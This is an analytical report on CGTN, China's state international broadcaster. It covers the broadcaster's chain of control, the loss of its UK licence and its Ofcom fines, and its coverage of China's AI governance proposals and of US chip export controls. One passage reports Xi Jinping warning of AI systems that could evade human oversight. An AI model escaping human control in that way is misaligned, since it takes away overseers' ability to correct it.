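# CGTN, China's state international broadcaster, and its coverage of AI governance

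## What CGTN is, who controls it, and why it lost its UK licence

China Global Television Network (CGTN) is the international arm of China Central Television (CCTV), the Chinese state broadcaster. It is based in Beijing and runs television channels, websites and social media accounts for audiences outside China. CGTN covers artificial intelligence, a field in which the Chinese government writes domestic rules, proposes international ones and disputes US limits on the sale of advanced chips. How to interpret that coverage depends partly on who decides what CGTN broadcasts, and some of the best public evidence about this comes from a UK licensing case.

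CGTN began as CCTV-9, an all-English channel that CCTV launched around the turn of the century and later renamed CCTV News. CCTV added Spanish and French channels in 2007, Arabic and Russian ones in 2009 and an English documentary channel in 2011. At the end of 2016 it gave all six the CGTN name. A Reuters report published by Fortune, *China’s CCTV Launches Global “Soft Power” Media Network to Extend Influence* (2016), described the launch as a way to re-brand China overseas. CGTN now publishes online in many more languages than it broadcasts in. The language menu above its article *CMG shines at 2026 Arab Media Summit* (2026) lists more than 20 editions, including Hausa, Hebrew, Lao and Esperanto. The network has production centres in Nairobi, Washington and London, according to Lingua Sinica's profile, *China Global Television Network (CGTN)*.

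### The chain of control

In March 2018 China's leadership merged CCTV and CGTN with the country's two national radio networks to form China Media Group. The Communist Party's Publicity Department leads the group. The department's Chinese name also translates as "Propaganda Department", which Lingua Sinica prefers.

A Global Editorial Board at China Global Television Network Corporation (CGTN Corporation) selects and organises CGTN's programmes. CCTV is the company's only shareholder and controls it. CCTV belongs to China Media Group, which answers to the Party. Ofcom (2021), the UK's communications regulator, based its account of the lower links in this chain on what CGTN and CGTN Corporation told it during an investigation, not on claims by CGTN's critics.

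An ownership chart shows who can give CGTN orders but not how often they do, and CGTN's staff in the United States have said that nobody does. In December 2018 the US Department of Justice determined that CGTN had to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a disclosure law for people and organisations that act in the United States on behalf of foreign governments or parties. In the February 2019 filing, Ma Jing, who directed the US operation, wrote that CGTN had editorial independence from the state and worked much as other news media do. A month later she was summoned back to China. In February 2020 the State Department also designated CGTN a foreign mission, which requires its US operation to report staff and property to the department, roughly as an embassy does.

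Neither US measure tested what CGTN broadcasts, so they are weak evidence for or against Ma's claim. The British case is better evidence, because CGTN told the regulator that it intended to separate from CCTV and then did not. That plan suggests its newsroom was not already independent of the state broadcaster.

### How the licence was lost

Woods (2021), in *Ofcom Revocation of Star China Media Limited Broadcasting Licence*, sets out the two rules of British broadcasting law that mattered. First, the licence holder must be the company that provides the service, meaning that it has general control over which programmes the channel carries. It cannot sub-let the licence or act as another body's puppet. Second, under the Broadcasting Act 1990, a body whose objects are wholly or mainly political cannot hold a licence, and neither can any body it controls.

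Star China Media Limited held CGTN's UK licence. In early 2020 Ofcom received a complaint that the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled the company. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group that campaigns against televised confessions in China, says its own investigation led to the licence being revoked.

Ofcom's finding differed slightly from the complaint's allegation. It found that Star China Media did not choose or compile the schedule, and that none of the people who made decisions about the channel or managed it from day to day appeared to work for the company. Star China Media had a contract with CCTV to rebroadcast material that CCTV and CGTN Corporation supplied. In Ofcom's terms, it was the channel's distributor, not its provider, so it failed the first rule regardless of who owned it.

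CGTN did not contest this and accepted that Star China Media should no longer hold the licence. It proposed that CCTV split off its CGTN division and that the licence pass to a company that controlled the channel. Ofcom gave it time because it considered revoking a licence a serious interference with a broadcaster's freedom of expression. In September 2020 Ofcom received an application to transfer the licence to CGTN Corporation, but the application lacked information it considered crucial, and the promised restructuring had not taken place. CGTN repeatedly failed to answer further questions or report any progress.

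A complete application would probably also have failed because of the second rule. CCTV wholly owned CGTN Corporation and, as part of China Media Group, was under the Party's control. Ofcom had raised this problem in its provisional notice, and Woods records that CGTN Corporation offered no evidence to rebut it. The information it did supply about its corporate structure was limited and inconsistent. Ofcom revoked the licence on 4 February 2021 because the company holding it did not run the channel, and CGTN Corporation, which did, could not hold the licence.

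Ofcom's formal ground for revoking CGTN's licence was that the company holding it did not provide the service, a fact nobody disputed. Chinese Communist Party control was then a reason CGTN could not fix the problem by transferring the licence to the company that did. CGTN might have kept its licence if it had really separated from CCTV and the Party.

State funding did not disqualify CGTN from holding a licence. Ofcom noted in its announcement that no statute prevents state-funded organisations from holding broadcast licences. RT, which the Russian state finances, still had one on the day CGTN lost its own, despite a much longer record of breaching the Broadcasting Code, Ofcom's rulebook for programmes. Woods also states explicitly that the open cases about CGTN's content did not affect the decision. So although the revocation is strong evidence about who runs CGTN, it can't be used to judge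 whether the channel's reporting is accurate.

### The four fines

Ofcom dealt with the programmes themselves in separate proceedings. It can fine a company for breaches committed under a licence even after the licence has ended, and in 2021 it fined Star China Media four times, for a total of £425,000.

| Case | Programmes | Kind of breach | Fine | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong protests | Four editions of *The World Today* and one of *China 24*, August to November 2019 | Due impartiality | £125,000 | March 2021 |
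| Peter Humphrey | *China 24*, August 2013; *News Hour*, July 2014 | Fairness and privacy | £100,000 | March 2021 |
| Simon Cheng | *China 24*, November 2019 | Fairness and privacy | £100,000 | August 2021 |
| Gui Minhai | *News Desk*, January 2016; *The World Today*, February 2018 | Fairness and privacy | £100,000 | August 2021 |

On 8 March 2021 Ofcom imposed the first two fines, totalling £225,000, and published its findings that CGTN had treated Cheng and Gui unfairly. It did not impose fines in those two cases until August. The edition of *China 24* broadcast on 21 November 2019 breached the Code twice, in its treatment of the Hong Kong protests and in its treatment of Cheng.

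The Hong Kong case concerned due impartiality, the requirement that news programmes give appropriate weight to significant opposing views on matters of major controversy. The protests began against a bill that would have let Hong Kong send criminal suspects to mainland China for trial. Ofcom's *Notice of Sanction* (2021) records that all five programmes breached the impartiality requirement, and Ofcom judged the breaches serious.

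Star China Media argued against any penalty, and some of its points are persuasive. According to Ofcom's full decision, *Sanction 138 (20) CGTN*, the company noted that the channel had broadcast in the UK since 2003 with only one previous breach, in 2014, while RT had 14 on record since 2012. It added that the case had arisen from Ofcom's own monitoring rather than a viewer's complaint, and that the offending items were mostly short segments. It also argued that any harm was small because the channel's few viewers expected it "to present the Chinese perspective". That last argument is reasonable as mitigation, but it is hard to reconcile with Ma Jing's description of a news organisation like any other.

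The three remaining cases concern footage of detained people who appeared to confess. Peter Humphrey, a British investigator, was in Chinese custody when the channel, then called CCTV News, broadcast footage of him twice. In 2013 it showed him appearing to admit an offence, and in 2014 it showed him apologising for it. He later said the police had scripted both appearances. A second Ofcom *Notice of Sanction* (2021) gives the penalty for treating him unfairly and for unwarranted infringement of his privacy.

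In November 2019 Simon Cheng, a former employee of the British consulate in Hong Kong, told the BBC that he had been tortured in detention in mainland China. The next day CGTN broadcast police video that, its presenter said, showed Cheng soliciting prostitutes and admitting that he had broken the law. The presenter also referred to his "trial", although the police had placed him in administrative detention without one. Ofcom's *Sanction 145 (21) Star China Media Limited* explains that the word would have led viewers to think a court had tested the evidence. CGTN had not been present at the filming and had taken the footage from the social media page of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. It mentioned Cheng's allegation of torture, but gave no context for it and presented the police's account as fact.

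Gui Minhai, a Swedish publisher, disappeared from Thailand in 2015, and his disappearance made international news. In January 2016, CCTV News showed him saying that he had returned to China voluntarily to answer for a fatal drink-driving offence, and telling the Swedish government to stay out of the matter. The police had filmed him in custody, but CCTV News did not tell viewers this, or that his family and others disputed that he had returned voluntarily. His daughter Angela complained to Ofcom on his behalf. On consent, Ofcom's *Sanction 144 (21) Star China Media Limited* reasons that if anyone was putting pressure on Gui, it was likely to be the people conducting the interview.

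In both the Cheng and Gui cases, Ofcom found that the channel had good reason to doubt an official version of events but broadcast it without giving viewers those reasons. This is a more specific charge than "propaganda", and readers can check other coverage for the same omission. But the four cases involve only nine programmes over six years, all about protests or people in detention and none about technology. A handful of upheld complaints also cannot show how often a channel that broadcasts around the clock makes errors. Academic studies have larger samples and are better suited to that question.

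It is not public whether Star China Media ever paid its fines. In *The payment of fines by Star China Media Limited*, a reply to a freedom of information request, Ofcom confirmed that it held this information but declined to release it, citing a statutory bar on disclosure.

### Beijing's answer and the route through France

About half an hour after Ofcom announced the revocation, China's foreign ministry repeated its demand that the BBC apologise for its coverage of the pandemic in China. The ministry accused the BBC of "fake news" and ideological bias, and the BBC replied that its reporting was accurate and fair. The timing looked like retaliation, but the BBC's media editor wrote in *Ofcom revokes Chinese broadcaster CGTN's UK licence* that some well-informed people thought it was a coincidence.

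A week later, China barred BBC World News from broadcasting in the country. Safeguard Defenders, which is not a neutral party, described the ban as direct retaliation for the loss of CGTN's licence. The Chinese regulator said it had acted because the channel's reports on China were untruthful and unfair. Those grounds differed from Ofcom's, which concerned who controlled CGTN.

The loss of its British licence also took CGTN off screens elsewhere in Europe. The European Convention on Transfrontier Television, a Council of Europe treaty, allows a channel authorised in one member country to broadcast in the others. CGTN had relied on its UK licence for this, so Vodafone had to drop the channel from its German cable network. CGTN's managers turned to the French regulator, then called the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA), because a French satellite operator, Eutelsat, had carried the channel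 since 2016. In early March 2021 the CSA confirmed that CGTN now came under French jurisdiction. DW's *China's CGTN returns to German TV screens* (2021) reported that Vodafone restored the channel on 5 March.

The CSA decided which country's law applied to CGTN, not whether Ofcom had been wrong. Bermingham's *CGTN set to return to European screens* describes the ruling as automatic because Britain had left the European Union and CGTN had lost its UK licence. The CSA also warned that it would be "particularly attentive" to CGTN's compliance with French rules, including those on respect for human dignity and the honesty and independence of information. Industry watchers found the statement unusually stern.

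French jurisdiction also gave CGTN a legal way back into the UK, since both countries belong to the treaty, but finding a platform was difficult. On 20 August 2021 CGTN announced that it had "resumed broadcasting in the United Kingdom" on Freeview, the main free-to-air television service, and called this a matter of British public interest. CGTN did not explain in the announcement how this worked. According to RXTV's *CGTN announces return to the UK* (2021), selecting channel 264 opened a portal called Vision TV, which played CGTN over the internet. Some sets could not run it, and those that could first displayed a warning about unregulated content. Ofcom told Safeguard Defenders that streams of this kind did not need a broadcasting licence.

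The arrangement lasted a little over two years. CGTN left Freeview along with the Vision TV portal on 22 November 2023, but it was still available on the streaming service Rakuten TV, according to RXTV's *Two controversial news channels drop off Freeview* (2023). It is unclear whether Rakuten TV still carries the channel in 2026.

The British government has since moved to close the gap that CGTN used. Until 2026 a channel generally needed an Ofcom licence only if it appeared on one of five listed programme guides, the on-screen menus of services such as Freeview and Sky. A portal inside one of those guides could offer channels that nobody regulated. In February 2026, the *Government statement on the future regulation of television electronic programme guides* called the on-screen warnings inadequate and promised to regulate the portals. In May the minister responsible told Parliament that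 he had laid the regulations before it (Murray, 2026, *Television Selection Services and Electronic Programme Guides*). They took effect on 16 June. Some of the newly covered guides have needed a licence since 1 December 2026 and the rest will need one from 1 June 2027, according to *Regulated EPGs* (2024), a guidance page that Ofcom keeps up to date.

The new rules may make little difference to CGTN. A footnote to the UK government's statement exempts services under the jurisdiction of another country in the transfrontier treaty. The statement does not mention CGTN, but a Chinese channel under French jurisdiction appears to qualify. If so, a British platform could carry it without an Ofcom licence, and its absence from the main platforms would be their own choice. The government also decided, for now, to exclude from the rules guides available only on phones and laptops. The simplest way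 to watch CGTN in the UK in 2026 is on its website, which links to live television from the menu at the top of every news page.

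## How CGTN presents China's proposals for governing AI

When CGTN covers AI governance, it is reporting on the Chinese government's effort to promote its own policy to foreign countries. This differs from the subjects of Ofcom's cases, which concerned protests and people in detention. The channel takes much of its vocabulary on AI governance from a few official texts.

### The official proposals

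Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), groups its principles under development, security and governance. In the English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that AI brings huge opportunities as well as "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", and asks countries to give development and security equal weight. It also calls for ethical guidelines, risk assessments and decisions by consensus. It adds that all this should happen "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". That wording allows any government, including China's, to endorse the initiative without changing its domestic rules.

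The closing clause of the ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), promises developing countries equal rights, opportunities and rules in AI, along with aid. It also supports talks within the United Nations on creating an international body to govern AI.

On 26 July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, China's Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organisation. CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025) reported that it had a "potential headquarters in Shanghai". *China-proposed global AI cooperation organization expected to narrow global tech gap* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, presented the proposal as building on Xi's initiative. The government also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that month. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, an essay for CGTN, Xiao (2026) says the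 plan concentrates on training, technical exchanges, common standards and dialogue.

A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to a Fudan University centre's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

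The 2023 text envisaged a UN body, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Chinese officials still call the UN the main channel for governing AI. WAICO's independence is compatible with that position if the organisation sticks to training and technical help, but less so if it starts to write rules.

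### Who speaks on CGTN

The examples below come from fourteen CGTN items published between March 2025 and November 2026, one of them a set of interviews compiled by the Fudan centre. They illustrate how CGTN has covered AI governance, but because they are not a random sample, they cannot show how often it takes a particular approach.

Some of the items report official statements. On 15 September 2026, a journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about recent calls by US technology leaders to slow AI development and how China assesses the risks. CGTN's report, *China calls for global AI governance framework amid rapid advances* (2026), opened by saying that China had "called for a balanced approach" to AI. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) includes the journalist's question. In Xinhua's account, Guo said that fast progress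 made it more important to stop AI "getting out of control". He cited a safety framework that Chinese authorities had released the day before, and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He did not say whether China would support a slowdown, so the statement CGTN presented as a call by China was also a partial answer to an awkward question.

CGTN's signed opinion pieces carry a disclaimer. An editor's note on one by Xiao Qian describes it as the author's opinions and "not necessarily the views of CGTN". Xiao, vice dean of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University and a "special commentator for CGTN", wrote the essay shortly before WAIC 2026, after attending policy talks in Geneva. Xiao argues that AI governance is fragmenting, and that the gap between countries is now about who can shape AI, not only who can use it. Xiao lists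 export controls on advanced chips and rules that keep data inside a country's borders among the new barriers, but names no government as responsible and accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns.

That is a milder tone than Xi took days later, and the essay has some analytical content. But Xiao presents each Chinese initiative as a step forward and cites nobody who doubts that any of them will work. The disclaimer separates Xiao from the channel but does not add a second opinion.

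Gong Zhe, a senior science and technology editor at CGTN Digital, wrote in *AI for the many* (2025) that China was treating AI as "a shared global resource" and not as something for a technological elite. The article appears under a disclaimer that his views "in no way represent the views of CGTN", but they are very close to the government's.

Three of the four guests on CGTN's studio programme *Embrace the AI era* (2025), published on 30 September, work at Chinese institutions. They are Liang Zheng, who like Xiao is a vice dean of the Tsinghua institute, Zeng Yi and Gong Ke. The fourth, Edgar Perez, is a former vice president of Citibank. The programme discussed how to make AI governance "open, inclusive and effective", yet CGTN billed none of the guests as speaking for a foreign government, an AI company or another developing country.

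The programme promoted the Global Governance Initiative, a wider Chinese proposal for reforming international institutions that is easily confused with the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. CGTN told viewers that the wider proposal "aims to address" the challenges AI brings in ethics, regulation and security. In the headline of a follow-up clip, *Expert*, CGTN called it "key to building inclusive AI governance". Liang more modestly said that it offered "helpful ideas and guidelines", and named diverging national interests as a major obstacle.

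CGTN also interviews foreigners at conferences in China. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Cyrus Hodes, founder of AI Safety Connect, told the channel that "AI is more powerful than nuclear". CGTN does broadcast severe warnings about AI, but *Expert* (2026) presented this one as Hodes's reason for thinking that China has a major role in global safety standards, and its headline mentioned China's "crucial role".

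A television report from WAIC 2026 shows how such interviews can lose their nuance. CGTN titled it "Global guests praise establishment of WAICO", and Wu (2026), in *World AI Conference*, said that many international guests had praised the approach. Neither of the two foreign guests in the report praised WAICO itself on screen. Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme said that more cooperation on AI was needed, but added, "I think UN also has a lot to contribute". Danil Kerimi, who helps to oversee the World Intellectual Property Organization, discussed Xi's speech and found its promise of training places exciting, calling it "a real number that will have to be met".

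The Fudan centre's compilation, CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), appears to contain the same answer from Radwan, with an earlier part included. In that part, she hoped her agency would "be invited to participate" and said WAICO was so far mainly between countries, "which is great in itself". The broadcast version omitted both the compliment and the hint that the UN was still outside WAICO. The compilation also includes warmer remarks from other guests. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who heads an AI centre in Kenya, was "very happy" with the announcement because his university already belonged to a related training network.

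All the guests in the compilation had spoken at one forum, which Fudan University and its centre hosted. The only other speaker in Wu's report is a Fudan vice president who directs that centre. Wu interviewed nobody from any government, whether or not it had signed the agreement.

### The language CGTN shares with officials

CGTN often adopts official assessments as its own. On 17 June 2026 CGTN (2026) reported from a government press conference that China was speeding up work on WAICO. It then called the plan "a major step by China to practice multilateralism" and a response to "the call of the Global South" (developing countries), without attributing either description to a speaker. A month later Xi (2026), in the speech that Xinhua published as *Full text*, called WAICO "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South". The similar wording is unsurprising given who controls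 CGTN, but readers cannot tell reporting from endorsement in such a passage.

CGTN presents China as a supplier of shared technology in a similar way. In April 2025 its short clip *Analyst* (2025) paired Xi's statement that AI can be a "global public good" with a Beijing professor's view that China aims to narrow the digital divide. The clip used the professor to build on Xi's point rather than test it. In June 2026 the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said that AI should not belong to major countries and recommended a "people-centered approach", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). In November CGTN covered the Wuzhen summit in *People over algorithms* (2026), and an alternative headline described foreign guests as backing "human-centred algorithm governance".

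The UN appears in CGTN's coverage mostly through people with UN connections. Xiao quotes a UN scientific panel, CGTN introduced Zeng as a member of a UN advisory body, and both foreign guests in Wu's report have UN roles. A casual viewer could mistake this for UN support of China's proposals. Radwan said that her agency was ready to help, which falls short of backing a new organisation.

Developing countries do have less computing power, and some outside specialists think China's offer will appeal to them. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, published a collection of comments in its *Forum* after WAIC 2026. In it, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China considers the offer more attractive than most Chinese attempts to found technology bodies, which have not been very successful. But she also sees WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI systems, and wants to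 see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining ground. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, adds that China's claim to be a developing country is becoming harder to sustain. CGTN's report on the conference opening quotes a Chinese researcher who says China understands the Global South because it is a developing country itself.

### Three reports of one speech

Xi attended WAIC for the first time in 2026, as DW noted, and gave the opening speech on 17 July. CGTN published its report of the speech, *China vows to make AI a driver for shared prosperity* (2026), on its own site and as a press release. The Australian news agency AAP republished it, naming CGTN as the source and noting that AAP had no part in writing it. Two independent agencies also covered the opening, Reuters in *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (Chen, Hall and Baptista, 2026) and the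 Associated Press (AP) in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026).

| Subject | CGTN | Reuters: Chen and colleagues | AP: Ng and Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for developing countries | 5,000 places | Yes, without the number | 5,000 places |
| Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries | Yes, and opens with it | No | Yes |
| Xi on keeping AI under human control | No | Yes | No |
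| Xi on "overstretching" national security | No | No | Yes |
| Number of countries that signed up to WAICO | No | 29 | 29 |
| Competing US-led groupings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Possible Chinese limits on foreign access to its models | No | Yes | No |
| US accusations that Chinese firms copy American models | No | No | Yes, with China's denial |
| A speaker from a country receiving Chinese help | Yes | No | No |

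CGTN's article began with Pakistan's monsoon. An official at the country's meteorological department said the Chinese system, called MAZU, predicted floods and droughts more accurately. The article then moved to China's open-source models, which developers can download and adapt, and to World Bank findings on the gap between rich and poor countries. This useful material was missing from the Reuters and AP reports, which quoted consultants on what Xi's speech meant for the United States and China, but no one in the countries to which he was making his offer.

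Some of CGTN's figures are hard to check. It reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had lowered the barriers to entry by more than 90% "compared with some mainstream Western AI models", but did not name the models. It also reported that Chinese open-source models had been downloaded 10 billion times, citing only "official data".

The agencies also framed the speech by putting the United States in their headlines, although Reuters noted that Xi did not mention Washington when he pitched China's coalition as an alternative. CGTN left out Xi's criticism, aimed at Washington, of countries that place their own security above that of others, which AP treated as a main point. A likely explanation is that the article was meant for foreign editors and readers, who may find an account of flood warnings more persuasive than a diplomatic quarrel.

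CGTN's omission of the passage on human control matters more. Chen and colleagues called it Xi's clearest statement yet on AI safety, and reported that he had warned of AI systems that could evade human oversight. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, notes that Xi used the Chinese term 失控, "loss of control", and knows of no earlier occasion when he applied it to AI. Xinhua's English text words the passage on risk more gently, with AI "always under human control". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas Chinese leaders used to mention it near the end of a speech or in passing. CGTN's readers therefore missed what several specialists considered the newest part, but AP's readers missed it too, so the omission alone is weak evidence of political editing.

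CGTN's report differs more clearly from the other two in that it includes no dissenting views. The Reuters article compared WAICO's 29 members with the 35 countries that had joined a US statement on AI, and mentioned that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models. CGTN described Chinese openness without mentioning these possible limits, even though Reuters had first reported them earlier in the month. Ofcom objected to a similar omission in the Cheng and Gui cases, but the stakes are far lower in a conference report, and no regulator has ruled on this one. CGTN also covered the conference in other items, and Wu's report does give the number of signatories.

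### Control at home, and what the coverage is good for

Xi's speech included a promise to keep AI "secure and controllable". Arcesati explains that in Chinese policy "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Foreign readers need that explanation to understand what China is proposing, but neither Xiao's essay nor CGTN's report of the opening provides it. Neither piece discusses censorship of AI systems inside China, though two pieces about international policy are too few to judge how CGTN covers that censorship elsewhere. CGTN's handling of a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, would be a good further test, because the essay warned of threats to human survival and was aimed first at readers in China.

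CGTN is useful for following official positions as they develop. It reported on WAICO in June, a month before the signing, and on Guo's remarks the day he made them. It also publishes Chinese specialists in English who say more than a spokesperson would. Xiao describes what participants discussed in closed meetings in Geneva, and Liang acknowledges that national interests diverge. The official texts are better for the exact wording of a policy. Xinhua published Xi's speech in English on the afternoon he gave it, including the passages on human control and national security that CGTN's report left out.

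## How CGTN reports US chip controls and China's own restrictions

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department said the purpose was to limit China's ability to buy or make "high-end chips used in military applications", as quoted in *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

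The department loosened the rules in January 2026, allowing some sales to China if the US government received a share of the revenue and the chips passed through the United States for testing, according to the Fudan University centre that compiled CGTN's WAIC interviews. In November it tightened them for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said it wanted to stop these companies using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

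The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

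### The release of the H20

Searches found no CGTN report on the October 2022 rules or on Washington's April 2025 limits on the H20, a chip Nvidia makes for the Chinese market, though CGTN may well have covered both. CGTN's *China urges U.S. to remove more trade restrictions following Nvidia chip nod* (2025) covers Washington's July 2025 decision to let H20 sales resume.

The report opened with a demand from China's Ministry of Commerce that the United States "abandon zero-sum thinking" and keep removing "unreasonable" restrictions. It did not mention the military concern behind the controls. It cited the ministry's spokesperson and Commerce Minister Wang Wentao. Its only other source, and the only one from the American side, was Huang, who wanted to sell the chip and found the Chinese market very attractive.

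CGTN also reported the ministry's statement that Washington had "taken the initiative" to approve the sales, but not the US claim that the ministry was answering. US officials had linked the approval to Beijing's agreement to ease limits on rare earth exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Calls on US to Continue Reversing Export Controls After H20s* (2025). Wang (2025) explained in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* that the ministry was rejecting that account. Rhodium Group, a research firm, was closer to the American version, seeing the reversal partly as a response to Nvidia's lobbying and partly as a tacit admission that Chinese pressure over raw materials had worked.

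Three later CGTN pieces deal with the wider dispute over AI technology. *Innovation or 'theft'?* (CGTN, 2025) is an unsigned defence of DeepSeek. The other two concern a White House memo of April 2026 that accused Chinese firms of copying American models. *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (CGTN, 2026) is a news item, and *The fallout of US turning a technical term into a geopolitical weapon* (Xu, 2026) is a signed commentary.

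| CGTN item | Words for US policy | Motive ascribed to the US | US security reason | People cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGTN news, July 2025 | "unreasonable"; "suppression and containment" | Zero-sum thinking | Absent | Commerce ministry spokesperson, Wang Wentao, Jensen Huang |
| CGTN unsigned article, November 2025 | "external pressure"; "efforts to hold others back" | Fear of a competitor | Present, through a former White House adviser | The adviser, OpenAI, three outside researchers |
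| CGTN news, April 2026 | "smears"; "technological coercion" | Bias | Absent | Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun |
| Xu, commentary, April 2026 | "a dense web of constraints" | Anxiety about losing its lead | Named, then disputed | China's ambassador to the US |

Both news reports omit the American reason, while both opinion pieces mention it, if only to dispute it. Both news reports credit Xinhua, but Xinhua sometimes includes the US case. Its report on the November 2026 rule, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), gave Washington's stated aim in one clause before quoting the Foreign Ministry's protest. CGTN could have added a similar short clause in 2025. Two news reports are too few to show that CGTN habitually omits the US reason, and Xinhua's wording doesn't show how CGTN covered the November rule.

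### Three arguments against the controls

Chinese officials often argue that Washington uses security as a pretext for holding back a competitor. In the July 2025 report, the commerce ministry complained that US guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips interfered with "fair market competition". That guidance can reasonably be called protectionist, because it made it harder for buyers to choose a rival to Nvidia. The term fits the chip controls as a whole poorly, since protectionism normally shields domestic producers and these rules shut American producers out of a large market.

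American analysts support the broader claim that the United States wants to slow China down. CSIS wrote that the 2022 rules were intended to limit China's development in microelectronics for the foreseeable future. Rhodium Group wrote that the Biden administration sought as wide a lead as possible in AI. *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* (Wilkins, 2026) goes further and argues that "national security" is a vague term behind which Washington protects its economic power. The revenue share gives this argument some support, because a payment to the US government does not make a chip less useful to an army. But a government can want both a military and an economic advantage. Neither of CGTN's two news reports mentions that Washington gives a security reason.

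The second argument, that the controls hurt American companies, barely appears in these CGTN pieces. Xu came closest, warning that closing off outside ideas could make American innovation stagnate. *US' new chip export curbs seen as tech hegemony* (Ma, 2022), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, made the argument directly, citing officials and experts who said the rules would hurt US chip firms with large sales in China.

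The controls did cost Nvidia revenue, but they alone do not explain the sales it has missed since mid-2025, because Beijing then made that revenue harder to win back. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after CGTN reported Wang's hope that Nvidia would supply "high-quality and reliable products", China's internet regulator summoned the company to answer concerns that the H20 could be tracked and switched off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Digital Watch's *China pushes back on Nvidia chip sales, undercutting Trump’s proposed export deal* reported that Chinese authorities also sent firms private notices questioning their reliance on US chips. The Fudan centre puts more of the blame on Washington, and argues that the conditions set in January 2026 deepened Chinese fears of tampering.

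CGTN made the third argument, that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, most fully in its article on DeepSeek. It credited Georgetown University analysts John Bansemer and Kyle Miller with the view that US controls had forced Chinese researchers to work around weaker hardware, "accelerating rather than stalling indigenous solutions". Writers outside Chinese state media say similar things. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, argued that American containment was fuelling Xi's plans. Imran Khalid's essay *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026) cites an analysis that found Chinese chip-equipment makers far more mature than had seemed plausible a few years before.

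It is hard to tell how much the controls contributed to China's progress since 2022, because Beijing was also promoting domestic chips and nobody can observe how fast Chinese firms would have moved without the controls. The US rule of November 2026 suggests that good chips are still scarce in China, because Chinese companies would have little reason to rent American ones abroad if they could get enough at home. CGTN is probably right that the controls gave China a stronger motive to build its own chips, but they also seem to have kept computing power scarce there. Its article mentions this scarcity only as something that encourages ingenuity.

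### China's own export list

China also restricts technology exports. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft, which China's Ministry of Commerce explained in a published interview, would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict the export of AI tools that help to find software vulnerabilities. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, but using one through an app, a website or a programming interface would not. The draft also exempts technology that is already public.

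The ministry called the revision routine, said it targeted no particular country and noted that other major economies also have export controls. The headline of *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Global Times, another state outlet, called the revision a "necessary step" to safeguard national security. A month later the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of having "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security". Foreign coverage of the draft emphasized rivalry more. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) called it China's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to competing with Washington.

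The two governments' measures differ in ways that could justify different descriptions. The US rules single out China and a group of other countries, while the Chinese catalogue applies to every destination and leaves out products made with the listed technologies. But the ministry promised easier exports for joint work among WAICO members, so the Chinese controls are not wholly neutral between countries. That promise also seems inconsistent with the clause against exclusive groups in China's own Global AI Governance Initiative.

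Four searches found no CGTN report on the October draft, so CGTN's language about it cannot be tested directly, though CGTN may have covered it. The closest comparison is from July 2025, when CGTN reported on the Chinese catalogue and the H20 within three days of each other. In both cases, a government was relaxing some controls while keeping others.

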